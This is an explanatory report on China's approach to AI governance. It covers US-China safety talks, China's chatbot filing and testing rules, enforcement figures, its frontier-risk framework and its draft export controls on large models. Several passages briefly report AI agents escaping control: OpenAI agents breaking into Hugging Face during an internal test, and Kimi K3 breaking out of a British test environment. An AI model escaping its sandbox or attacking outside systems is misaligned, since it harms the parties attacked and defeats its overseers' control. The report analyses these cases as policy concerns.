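Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). China will also set up AI centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system.

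On security, the second of four themes in his speech, Xi asked countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to keep AI under human control. He also urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, Global Times). Washington justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, so this was a complaint about the controls.

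### Why Beijing prefers a broad body

An authority shared with Washington would give American officials some say over Chinese laboratories. Beijing would find this hard to accept even if the authority dealt only with safety, because it also regards AI as a matter of political control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). By contrast, China can decline a rule it dislikes in a large organisation that works by consultation.

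China can also expect plenty of support in such an organisation. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored the 2024 Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Most of them have no frontier laboratory to protect or restrain. They want training and cheap models, and China supplies both. Xinhua says users have downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times. Running AI jointly with the United States would make China one of the few countries Li had warned about.

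Access to technology is another reason. In two-party talks the Americans can refuse to discuss chips, as they tried to do in Geneva. At the UN, China can ask other countries, many of which would also like better access, to endorse a general principle against technology restrictions.

A broad body without the United States has no influence over OpenAI or Anthropic, which is a drawback for Beijing. Werbach expected China to gain influence in international organisations as the Trump administration dismissed global governance of AI, but thought the organisations might lose influence. If Beijing fears an accident in an American laboratory, it has to talk to Washington, and it has agreed to do so. But Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in Foreign Policy in August 2026 that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific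 objectives for the dialogue, so the Americans had shaped much of the agenda.

### The CCTV conditions

The nearest thing to a Chinese agenda is *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) ("Anthropic has caught the American disease"), posted on 30 August by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to the state broadcaster, CCTV. Most of the post attacks Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which it accuses of sending user data to remote servers without consent and taking decisions away from users. One of its examples is an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions", although users have to switch that on themselves. The post also criticises Washington for weakening an executive order on AI safety. The final order cut the period for government access to a model before release from 90 days to 30 and left participation voluntary.

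The post then sets two conditions for talks. The first is that they distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, which the Center for American Progress also wanted as a starting point. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the post says this line "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties", so Washington could not simply present a list of dangerous capabilities for China to accept. But the criticism of Claude Code suggests that Beijing would count American data collection as a security threat, just as Washington does distillation. Each government would then be asking the other to treat its complaint as a shared danger.

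The second condition is that the United States prove its rules are "equally effective against its own companies", in the translation quoted by the Center for American Progress. Under this condition, before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks, Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic, have outsiders audit them, and publish the purpose and rules of their "identification mechanisms". The think tank believes the United States has mostly met this condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, and Washington has restricted the release of some American models while leaving Chinese open-weight ones alone.

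This is too generous to Washington. The federal government has kept its framework for frontier models secret, so China cannot tell whether the rules are equal. The Illinois audits are more than a year away, and an investigation of OpenAI doesn't address a complaint about how Anthropic identifies its users.

The post proposes that "joint testing and possible regulation" of "capabilities that could genuinely cause serious harm" could follow. It does not specify who would run the tests or on whose models. If each country ran the same tests on its own models, the result would be parallel national rules. Having Chinese and American testers examine each other's unreleased models would be close to mutual inspection, which Chinese officials have not offered in any public text. Because regulation is only "possible", neither country would be committed to regulating anything, even after a model failed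 a test.

China would probably gain more new access from joint testing than the United States would. American testers can already examine open-weight Chinese models, as they did with Kimi K3 in July, but Chinese testers can't do the same with Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg has reported that Chinese officials fear someone could use Mythos against their country and question why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes. A fair exchange would have to include unreleased Chinese models.

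The post is less official than a ministry statement, since no official signed it and the government can disown it. But Bloomberg says the account often signals official thinking, and an attack on an American company three weeks before high-level talks is unlikely to have gone out against the government's wishes. The two conditions are best read as an opening position. According to Bloomberg, the post made equal rules a precondition for "substantive" talks, yet Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI on schedule in September. Neither condition appears in the Chinese foreign ministry's published list of results from the talks.

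### Chinese views on slowing down

On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his plan for pacing, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun was asked about it and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, The Korea Times reported. He was objecting to Amodei's warnings about China, and did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". On 19 September Yuyuan Tantian wrote that people like Amodei only wanted to slow down those who were catching up, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：用Anthropic等于把数据交给美国* ("Chinese state media: using Anthropic means handing data to the US").

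Chen Yixin's essay came out the day after Amodei's, so it was probably not a reply. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, according to Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* ("China prepares for AI to break loose"). He also accused "some countries" of using national security as a pretext to restrict access to technology, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet drawing on the Washington Post. In these passages, he was worried about powerful AI under American control.

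Some Chinese scientists fear that nobody will be able to control advanced AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, helps lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for an international regime that would eventually prevent the development of models capable of causing a global catastrophe. Such a regime would need far more authority than WAICO has.

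Other Chinese writers see calls for restraint mainly as a commercial or political tactic. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticises a paper that the company released the week Trump visited Beijing. In one of the two scenarios for 2028 in Anthropic's paper, the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules.

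Anthropic's warning may be true despite the company's commercial interest. But Chinese readers have good reason to suspect containment, since Amodei openly wants both a slowdown and continued export controls.

Xiao Qian takes a position between the scientists and the sceptics. Xiao wants the governments to start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, for instance by agreeing on types of critical infrastructure that AI-enabled attacks must not target. A joint technical group would meet regularly to compare methods of testing models and reporting incidents, and each government would name emergency contacts. Xiao also wants scientists from both countries to be able to meet without risking their careers or future travel. None of this would bind either government. Xiao asks Washington to avoid new technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The November rule on rented chips imposed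 a new restriction just before such a round.

### Concern or bargaining

Beijing may really worry about losing control of AI. China included human control in the 2023 Initiative, before it had any talks with Washington to influence, and its internet regulator has listed loss of control among AI's risks since 2024. The Communist Party also has a selfish reason to worry, because the Center for American Progress is surely right that an AI system causing chaos across China could threaten the party's rule.

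The other reading is that Beijing talks about safety to win concessions on export controls. In Geneva in 2024, its delegation dismissed the subject of runaway AI and raised chips instead. Xi again discussed the two subjects together at the WAICO launch. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described China's leaders as acutely concerned about falling further behind the United States, and a government with that fear would want any safety agreement to help it catch up.

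But if American chips were Beijing's main goal, Chinese companies would presumably have ordered more of the H200s they are now allowed to buy. This is only weak evidence against the second reading, because Beijing may still want better chips or the machines to make them.

The two motives can also coexist. Beijing's concern is probably real, but seems to be at least as much about what Americans might do with AI as about what AI might do on its own. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggests that Mythos made AI safety much more important in U.S.-China relations. Even if Mythos always obeyed its operators, it was alarming as an American weapon.

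Beijing could show which motive is stronger by giving something up without getting a concession on chips in return. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes talks on technical dangers that would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. If China sent its best technical experts to such talks, that would be strong evidence that it is worried about those dangers. A refusal would be weaker evidence of the opposite, because a worried government might still reject talks that leave out what it sees as the main injustice.

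Limits on open-weight models would be a harder test. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful, and Xiao cites the case as an argument for cooperation. But Kimi K3 later broke out of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, according to Realtid. If Chinese regulators stopped the release of a model like that and said it was too hard to control, China would give up some of the influence it gains abroad from free models. The Center for American Progress notes that some experts think Xi's speech hinted at such restrictions.

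China could also use the incident channel to report an accident at a Chinese laboratory before anyone else discovered it, or let American testers examine an unreleased Chinese model. It would have little reason to do either if it were only bargaining. Its domestic rules are also useful evidence of its motives, because they burden Chinese companies whether or not Washington offers anything in return.

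## How Chinese AI regulation works

Most Chinese AI rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. Before releasing a chatbot, the company must check its training data, test the answers, send the results to the government and wait for a filing number. The main rules date from 2023, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives them in English. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship.

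Filing is required for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Most chatbots open to the public would meet at least one of these criteria.

### From training data to a filing number

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to release a chatbot. It would work through a national safety standard, in force since 1 November 2025, which a research centre at Georgetown University has translated as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard sets these minimum tests:

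| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample of any size | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% safe |
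| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The company checks each source of data for "illegal and unhealthy" content before and after collecting it, and can't use a source that fails. The term covers 29 kinds of content, from calls to overthrow the state to breaches of copyright. The company also needs records of where its data came from. If the data contain personal information, it needs each person's consent or another legal basis. A company that trains on billions of web pages can't realistically ask everyone named on them for consent. CSET says it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

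The company then tests the model's answers. The 31 risks are the same 29 plus two that matter in sensitive services such as medicine, where answers must also be accurate and useful. The pass mark is 90%, so a model can give 100 unsafe answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. Users would probably see a smaller share of unsafe answers, because the test questions concern risky subjects and the testers judge the model's raw output before any filtering. The sample is large enough to catch most weak models. A model that gave unsafe answers 11% of the time would pass by luck about one time in six, and one at 13% would almost never pass.

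A bigger weakness is that the company writes the questions. It must include at least 50 on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14, for a total of 1,130. The standard lets the company choose the subjects of the remaining 870 and the difficulty of every question.

The last test in the table is meant to stop a company from making its chatbot safer by having it refuse every question about politics. The questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so the company has to train the model to discuss these subjects in a way officials will accept.

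The company next sends its self-assessment to the cyberspace office of its province, along with material such as its list of banned keywords and its test questions. Officials there put their own questions to the model, usually through a test account, and can tell the company to fix problems. Once satisfied, they send the file to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it and issues the filing number. In February 2026 the Beijing city office said that it had given companies individual guidance and cut the average time for a filing to two months, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (gmt8press, 2026).

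In practice, "filing" works like a licence, because a company needs the number before it can release the service, although the word suggests that it only has to inform the government. Apple had to go through the procedure too. According to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026), a Reuters report, Apple trained a model specifically for China with Alibaba's support. Regulators approved Apple's AI features for iPhones in July 2026, and Shanghai's cyberspace office announced in November that Apple had registered them for tablets and laptops. Chinese users were due to get the features in December, more than two years after Americans did. Filing probably explains only part of that delay, since Apple also had to find a Chinese partner.

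A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's filed model registers the application with the local cyberspace office and receives a launch number. Officials then normally skip the full review of the underlying model's training, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), which was written for a consultancy. The company still needs its own content filters and privacy protections.

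### After release

Once the chatbot is public, the company must display the model's name and its filing or launch number. Since September 2025 it has also had to put two labels on its output, as Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* ("Key developments in China's AI governance in 2025") describes. One label must be visible or audible, such as a watermark reading "generated by AI". The other is hidden in the file's metadata, where other platforms can detect it.

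The safety standard also requires the company to scan what users type and to warn them that it may suspend anyone who repeatedly enters illegal or unhealthy material. The company must give users an easy way to stop it from training on their conversations, such as a setting within four clicks of the main screen. If it discovers illegal output, the 2023 measures require it to stop and remove the content, correct the fault by retraining the model or other means, and tell the authorities.

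China therefore already has part of the domestic reporting system that Triolo considers necessary for the incident channel. According to Mondaq, rules the CAC published in September 2025 give ordinary network operators four hours to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial cyberspace office. A separate guide for generative AI covers events such as large data leaks and serious violations of "socialist core values". It calls for immediate reporting if five such incidents occur within 24 hours, if more than 10,000 users are affected, or if the incident could harm society. These triggers would be more likely to catch a chatbot that suddenly produced banned content than an agent that quietly escaped from a test.

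Inspectors from the CAC and other departments can require a company to explain its training data, the rules its annotators followed and how its algorithms work. The company must also give them technical support and data, and the inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. The Chinese government can already demand much of the information that a foreign inspector would want under a joint agreement, at least from companies that offer services to the public.

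### Laws, measures and standards

The rules have built up over several years:

| In force since | Rule | Kind | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Departmental measure | Companies file influential algorithms and let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| 10 January 2023 | Deep synthesis, meaning AI-made or altered media | Departmental measure | Providers verify users' identities, label realistic fakes and tell users to get consent before altering someone's face or voice |
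| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services | Departmental measure | Providers assess and file public services and answer for their content |
| 1 September 2025 | Labelling of AI content | Departmental measure | Providers add visible and hidden labels |
| 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Law | The state supports AI development and strengthens ethics rules and risk monitoring |
| 15 July 2026 | Human-like interaction services | Departmental measure | Providers limit emotional dependence and protect minors |

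The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, which can set heavy penalties. The Standing Committee adopted an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025) ("AI Monthly"). The law now allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases, a small sum for a company the size of Alibaba.

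Government departments can issue a measure without going through the legislature, so they can respond quickly to a new product, but they have much less freedom to set penalties. The 2023 measures refer regulators to existing laws for most penalties. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

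A technical standard supplies the numbers and test methods. A catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), lists the generative AI standard as "recommended", so a company does not break the law just by missing one of its targets. But the standard is meant to support filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would have to find another way to persuade the local cyberspace office that its chatbot was safe.

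China has no general AI law, although DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) reported that the State Council had announced work on one. Instead, the government has written separate rules for each new use. *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (China Daily, 2026) reports that officials have drawn up about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. A draft law on cyberbullying would also require platforms to trace AI-generated abuse, according to *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (AsiaOne, 2026).

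The rules can be very specific. The human-like interaction measures, for example, cover services that imitate a person's character and style of communication to provide continuing emotional contact. A provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace office in certain cases, such as when it has at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Zhang and Cai (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* ("In force today: a guide to the new rules on human-like AI"). If a user seems to be growing dependent, the service must display a reminder that they are talking to a machine.

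### Who does what

The CAC is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission on cybersecurity, with the same staff working under both names. It writes most of the rules on public AI, usually together with other departments, and decides on filings. The provincial offices handle much of the daily work, including first reviews, registrations and many of the penalties.

Six other bodies signed the 2023 measures, among them the industry, science, education and public security ministries. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms companies and promotes AI in industry. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and handles research ethics. The Ministry of Commerce did not sign, but it writes guidance for AI in commerce and controls exports of Chinese technology, so it would matter in any technology deal with Washington.

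The police, under the Ministry of Public Security, deal with people who use AI to commit crimes or spread false information. The broadcasting regulator supervises AI-generated video on streaming platforms. The market regulator handles unfair competition between AI companies and jointly issues national standards.

A committee called TC260 prepares cybersecurity standards, including the one for generative AI. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped draft that standard, alongside universities and a police research institute. The companies' engineers know which tests are practical, but the companies also have an interest in pass marks their models can meet.

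### What the rules leave out

The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank, for example, can give its employees a chatbot without filing it. A service sold only to foreigners also appears to fall outside the measures. If a foreign service reaches users in China and breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to block it.

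The human-like interaction measures exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools unless they involve continuing emotional contact, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) ("China brings in rules on human-like AI interaction").

Because the 2023 measures exempt research, a Chinese laboratory could train the most capable model in the world and use it internally for months without filing it. Developers can lose control of a model during internal use, as happened when the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident, the CAC might never have seen the model.

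Some research projects in China need an ethics review. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments proposed more detailed rules for AI. Under the draft, experts would conduct a second review of certain projects, including some on highly autonomous decision systems, according to Mondaq.

The 2023 measures cover companies that offer a model through an app or a programming interface, but they contain nothing specific about publishing an open-weight model for others to download. Anyone who uses such a model to run a public chatbot in China has to file that service, but people who run the model privately or abroad do not.

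### Filings, removals and penalties

The CAC published its latest figures on 20 November 2026 in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) ("Notice on filed generative AI services, September to October 2026"). The earlier figures in the table come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

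| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 37 a month in 2025. ABC Color points out that the totals count services and applications, so they don't equal the number of models or companies. They are also a poor measure of how strict the CAC is, because the November notice doesn't include how many filings officials rejected or how many companies gave up.

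Many products reach the public without proper filing. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against AI abuses, and in the first phase officials removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026). That is almost nine times the number of services and applications on the two registers at the end of June. Some of the removed products had broken other rules, such as labeling requirements, and many were probably small agents users had built on larger platforms. Officials also took down more than six million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets, and suspended over 26,000 accounts.

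The CAC also relies on companies to enforce its rules. Huawei now checks filings and labels before it lets generative AI products into its app store. Mondaq reports that 15 large platforms and other AI services in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 agents by June 2025 under the guidance of the city's cyberspace office.

Penalties for large companies can be mild. In April 2026 regulators found that three ByteDance products (a video editor, a character chat app and an image and video generator) had not labelled AI content properly. They summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered corrections and took action against the people responsible, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026) ("Mainland regulators act against several ByteDance AI products over labelling"). The article mentions no fine or suspension.

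Individuals can face harsher treatment. Police handled more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumours in the first half of 2026 and took action against more than 190 people, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局公布 10 起 AI 造谣典型案例* (2026) ("Police ministry publishes ten typical cases of AI rumours"). They used criminal measures in three of the ten published cases and imposed administrative penalties in the other seven. One of the three criminal cases was against a man who had made a fake video showing the collapse of the Zhangjiajie glass bridge, a tourist attraction.

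The rules also change companies' behaviour before anyone imposes a penalty. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed the feature that let users build their own agents on the day the human-like interaction measures took effect, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, blames the cost of compliance and the vague idea of "emotional" interaction, and thinks companies would rather drop a feature than risk breaking a rule they can't interpret (Song and Wen, 2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, "New rules on human-like AI take effect"). Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, the CAC classed only one as a human-like interaction service.

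### Censorship and consumer protection

Critics see the system mainly as a way to keep AI under the Party's political control. The 2023 measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and ABC Color describes this duty as part of Beijing's wider system for controlling information online. Banned content includes material that harms the nation's image, a category that could cover ordinary criticism of the government.

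The safety standard supports this criticism. A company's keyword list must contain at least 200 terms for each of the eight risks under socialist core values, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for privacy, defamation or copyright. The reason may be partly practical, since keywords are a poor way to detect a breach of privacy.

The question bank has the same bias. It must include at least 20 questions on each of the seven risks to individual rights, such as privacy, reputation and health. In a bank of the minimum 2,000 questions, that can be as few as 140, or 7%. A model could answer all 140 unsafely and still meet the 90% pass mark if its other answers were good. The eight core-values risks need at least 50 questions each, or 20% of the bank, so a model that failed all of those would fail the test. A filing number is therefore much better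 evidence of political compliance than of respect for privacy.

The core-values category covers more than political content. Three of its eight risks are mainly threats to the state: subversion, harm to national interests or image, and separatism. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information, which many democratic governments also restrict in some form.

Other rules protect users from companies. Providers of human-like services may not share users' interaction data with third parties, according to gmt8press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). But the privacy rules restrict companies much more than the state, whose inspectors can demand data and technical help.

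The rules on minors address harm to children, a problem with no obvious connection to politics. In June 2025 Chinese media reported that a chat app had drawn a ten-year-old girl into sexual conversations and encouraged her to cut her wrists. Providers may no longer offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a guardian's consent to provide other human-like services to children under 14, according to AFPBB News' *中国で7月から未成年者への仮想パートナー提供などのサービスを厳禁へ* ("China to ban virtual partners for minors from July"). Providers must also offer a mode that lets guardians control a child's use and spending. Xue doubts that private one-to-one conversations will be easy to supervise.

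Regulators have also acted against fraud. In autumn 2026 they penalised 3,961 accounts for using AI to impersonate public figures, according to ITHome's *网信部门整治 AI 假冒公众人物* (2026) ("Regulators tackle AI impersonation of public figures"). Some used celebrities' faces or cloned voices to sell goods.

The campaign against rumours is harder to classify. Most governments would want to stop a fake video of a disaster, but the ten police cases also include false stories about a swapped university entrance exam paper and unsafe school uniforms. True stories on those subjects would embarrass officials. Chinese police decide what counts as a rumour, usually without an independent court or newspaper to contradict them, so they could use the same powers to suppress an accurate report.

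## How China handles frontier and catastrophic risks

China has binding rules for public AI services but only non-binding guidance on loss of control and weapons. A company can't release a chatbot to the Chinese public without a filing number, and getting one depends mostly on what the chatbot writes. No published rule requires the company to check, before using a new model internally, whether it could escape its operators or help someone make a pathogen. Officials have advised developers about both dangers since 2024. In November 2026 they promised standards and legislation that could make some of this advice mandatory.

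### The safety framework

The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) released on 15 September 2025. The first version came out a year earlier, after the Communist Party's leaders called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", according to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024).

In the first version of the framework, the committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people. Version 2.0 keeps the warning and makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. The suggested remedies include keeping critical decisions under human control and having ways to stop a system in an emergency. The committee also worries that models learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from their training data, and that terrorists could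 extract that knowledge. It had already advised developers in 2024 to keep such sensitive material out of the data.

*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes version 2.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* as a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life cycle. The change is smaller than this suggests, because version 1.0 already placed risks at every stage from design to maintenance.

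Neither version is a law, a departmental measure or a national standard, so a company that ignores the framework faces no penalty. The framework also sets no level of ability at which a developer should stop training.

TC260 can turn its advice into national standards, though. It first published its tests for chatbots as a technical document in February 2024, and by November 2025 they were the national standard that companies now work through before filing. The committee could do the same for loss of control, but so far it has published more advice. Its Ethics-Safety Guidelines of May 2026, which stress human leadership over AI systems, are a "principle-based and reference technical document", according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

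### The benchmark

In July 2026 a research centre led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for AI models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the centre considers existing frameworks inadequate and wants a standard testing platform to help companies comply. Testers would give models large numbers of automatically generated inputs, under human supervision. The benchmark would cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness.

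The benchmark would cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the safety standard for public chatbots, so the centre has probably reused that list. If it has, the benchmark will mostly measure whether a model produces banned, discriminatory or private material. The robustness tests should help against misuse, because they include "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. But none of the six dimensions obviously covers whether a model can break into a computer network, copy itself or deceive the people testing it, so a model could do well on all six and still behave like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

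The benchmark is one of many technical projects. By August 2026 China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards, and several cities were trying out ethics reviews, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The total doesn't show how many of these standards deal with catastrophic risks.

### The November plan and the AI law

A more ambitious plan came from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, told reporters that the NDRC was speeding up legislation to supervise AI from development to use. The legislation would cover data, computing power and algorithms, and would apply safety standards and ethical guidelines throughout a model's life. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*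 ("China plans to issue a set of standards on AI management") gives the fullest account of his briefing.

Wang also said that developers and operators must strengthen their risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The disclosure requirement is the most useful part of the plan for an incident channel with Washington, because it might cover the escapes from testing that existing reporting rules would probably miss. Its value would depend largely on whether companies had to tell the government, the public or both, and how quickly.

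Other parts of the plan would help companies. They would get transition periods and guidance, and each sector would have "sandboxes" where firms could experiment under lighter rules. The government would review the rules regularly and change those that were no longer suitable. Wang promised continued support for open AI development until 2030.

According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, Bloomberg read the plan as an attempt to strike a balance while recognising that AI could get out of control or help cyberattackers. Loss of control was one concern among many. ITHome reported that Wang also spoke at the briefing about job losses, deepfakes, emotional dependence on chatbots and tracing people who misuse AI.

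He also said AI safety was beyond any one company, industry or country, and called for governments to share warnings about vulnerabilities and risks and to work out safety standards together, according to Sina Finance. As evidence, he said a Chinese model, presumably GLM-5.2 in the Hugging Face case, had recently helped deal with an international security emergency. He wanted this cooperation to take place "under multilateral frameworks", so he was not offering Washington a special arrangement.

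China's NDRC promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to ITHome, but China has not announced a date for one. The promise was a change of direction, because the legal guide Chambers had described lawmakers as moving away from earlier plans for a single law. The NDRC can help draft the law, but only the legislature can pass it, usually after two or three readings, and nobody has announced a first reading. The standards are likely to arrive sooner, since they don't need the legislature's approval.

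### Three tests for a powerful model

On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls that would be its first controls of any kind to depend directly on how powerful a model is. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026"), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three are in AI, twelve in solar power and five in biomedicine. A company may not export a prohibited technology and needs a licence to export a restricted one. Of the AI items, six would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* ("Revising the technology export catalogue, part one").

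A large model's core technology would become restricted if the model met any one of three tests:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It is at a "global leading level", meaning in the world's top ten.

The controls would cover the model's weights (its learned parameters), important checkpoints saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A company that kept the finished model in China but sold the training methods abroad would still need a licence.

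No released Chinese model met the first test as of 20 October, according to ChinaTalk (2026). The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold, by Epoch AI's estimates. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure, as does California's current law on frontier models. That a Chinese draft also uses it suggests the two countries could agree on a number, but this one would currently cover American models and no Chinese ones.

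More models meet the second test. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with over 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai have models with around 1 trillion or more, and their next ones may exceed 2 trillion. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

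A model can pass the second test while falling far short of the first because most large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of the model for each token. By Alibaba's usual naming, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token. If Alibaba trained the model on 30 trillion tokens (an invented figure), training would take 6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ calculations. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 175 trillion tokens. Counting parameters is therefore a better way to catch large Chinese models, although a developer could avoid the parameter test by designing its next model to have 1.9 trillion.

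The third test is the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk, a model could qualify through its overall performance, specialised abilities, number of uses worldwide, safety or training efficiency. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any, and organisations often rank the same models differently. A weak but cheap model could qualify through usage alone. A model could also qualify by being one of the ten safest, which seems an odd reason to restrict it if the purpose is to prevent accidents.

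A model of any size can also fall under the controls because of its training data. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category. Models trained on "important data", whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, would need a licence. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes an exception for models in which such data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the data do not substantially improve research in the relevant field, the developer takes safety measures and the model does not reproduce the data. Important data that anyone can lawfully obtain would not count. Bloomberg's report seems to combine the data rule with the parameter test, but the law firm treats them as separate.

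### What counts as an export

People abroad can use a model that never leaves China. According to Xinhua's account of its briefing, the commerce ministry said an export takes place when restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows how this rule would apply to a model that meets one of the three tests.

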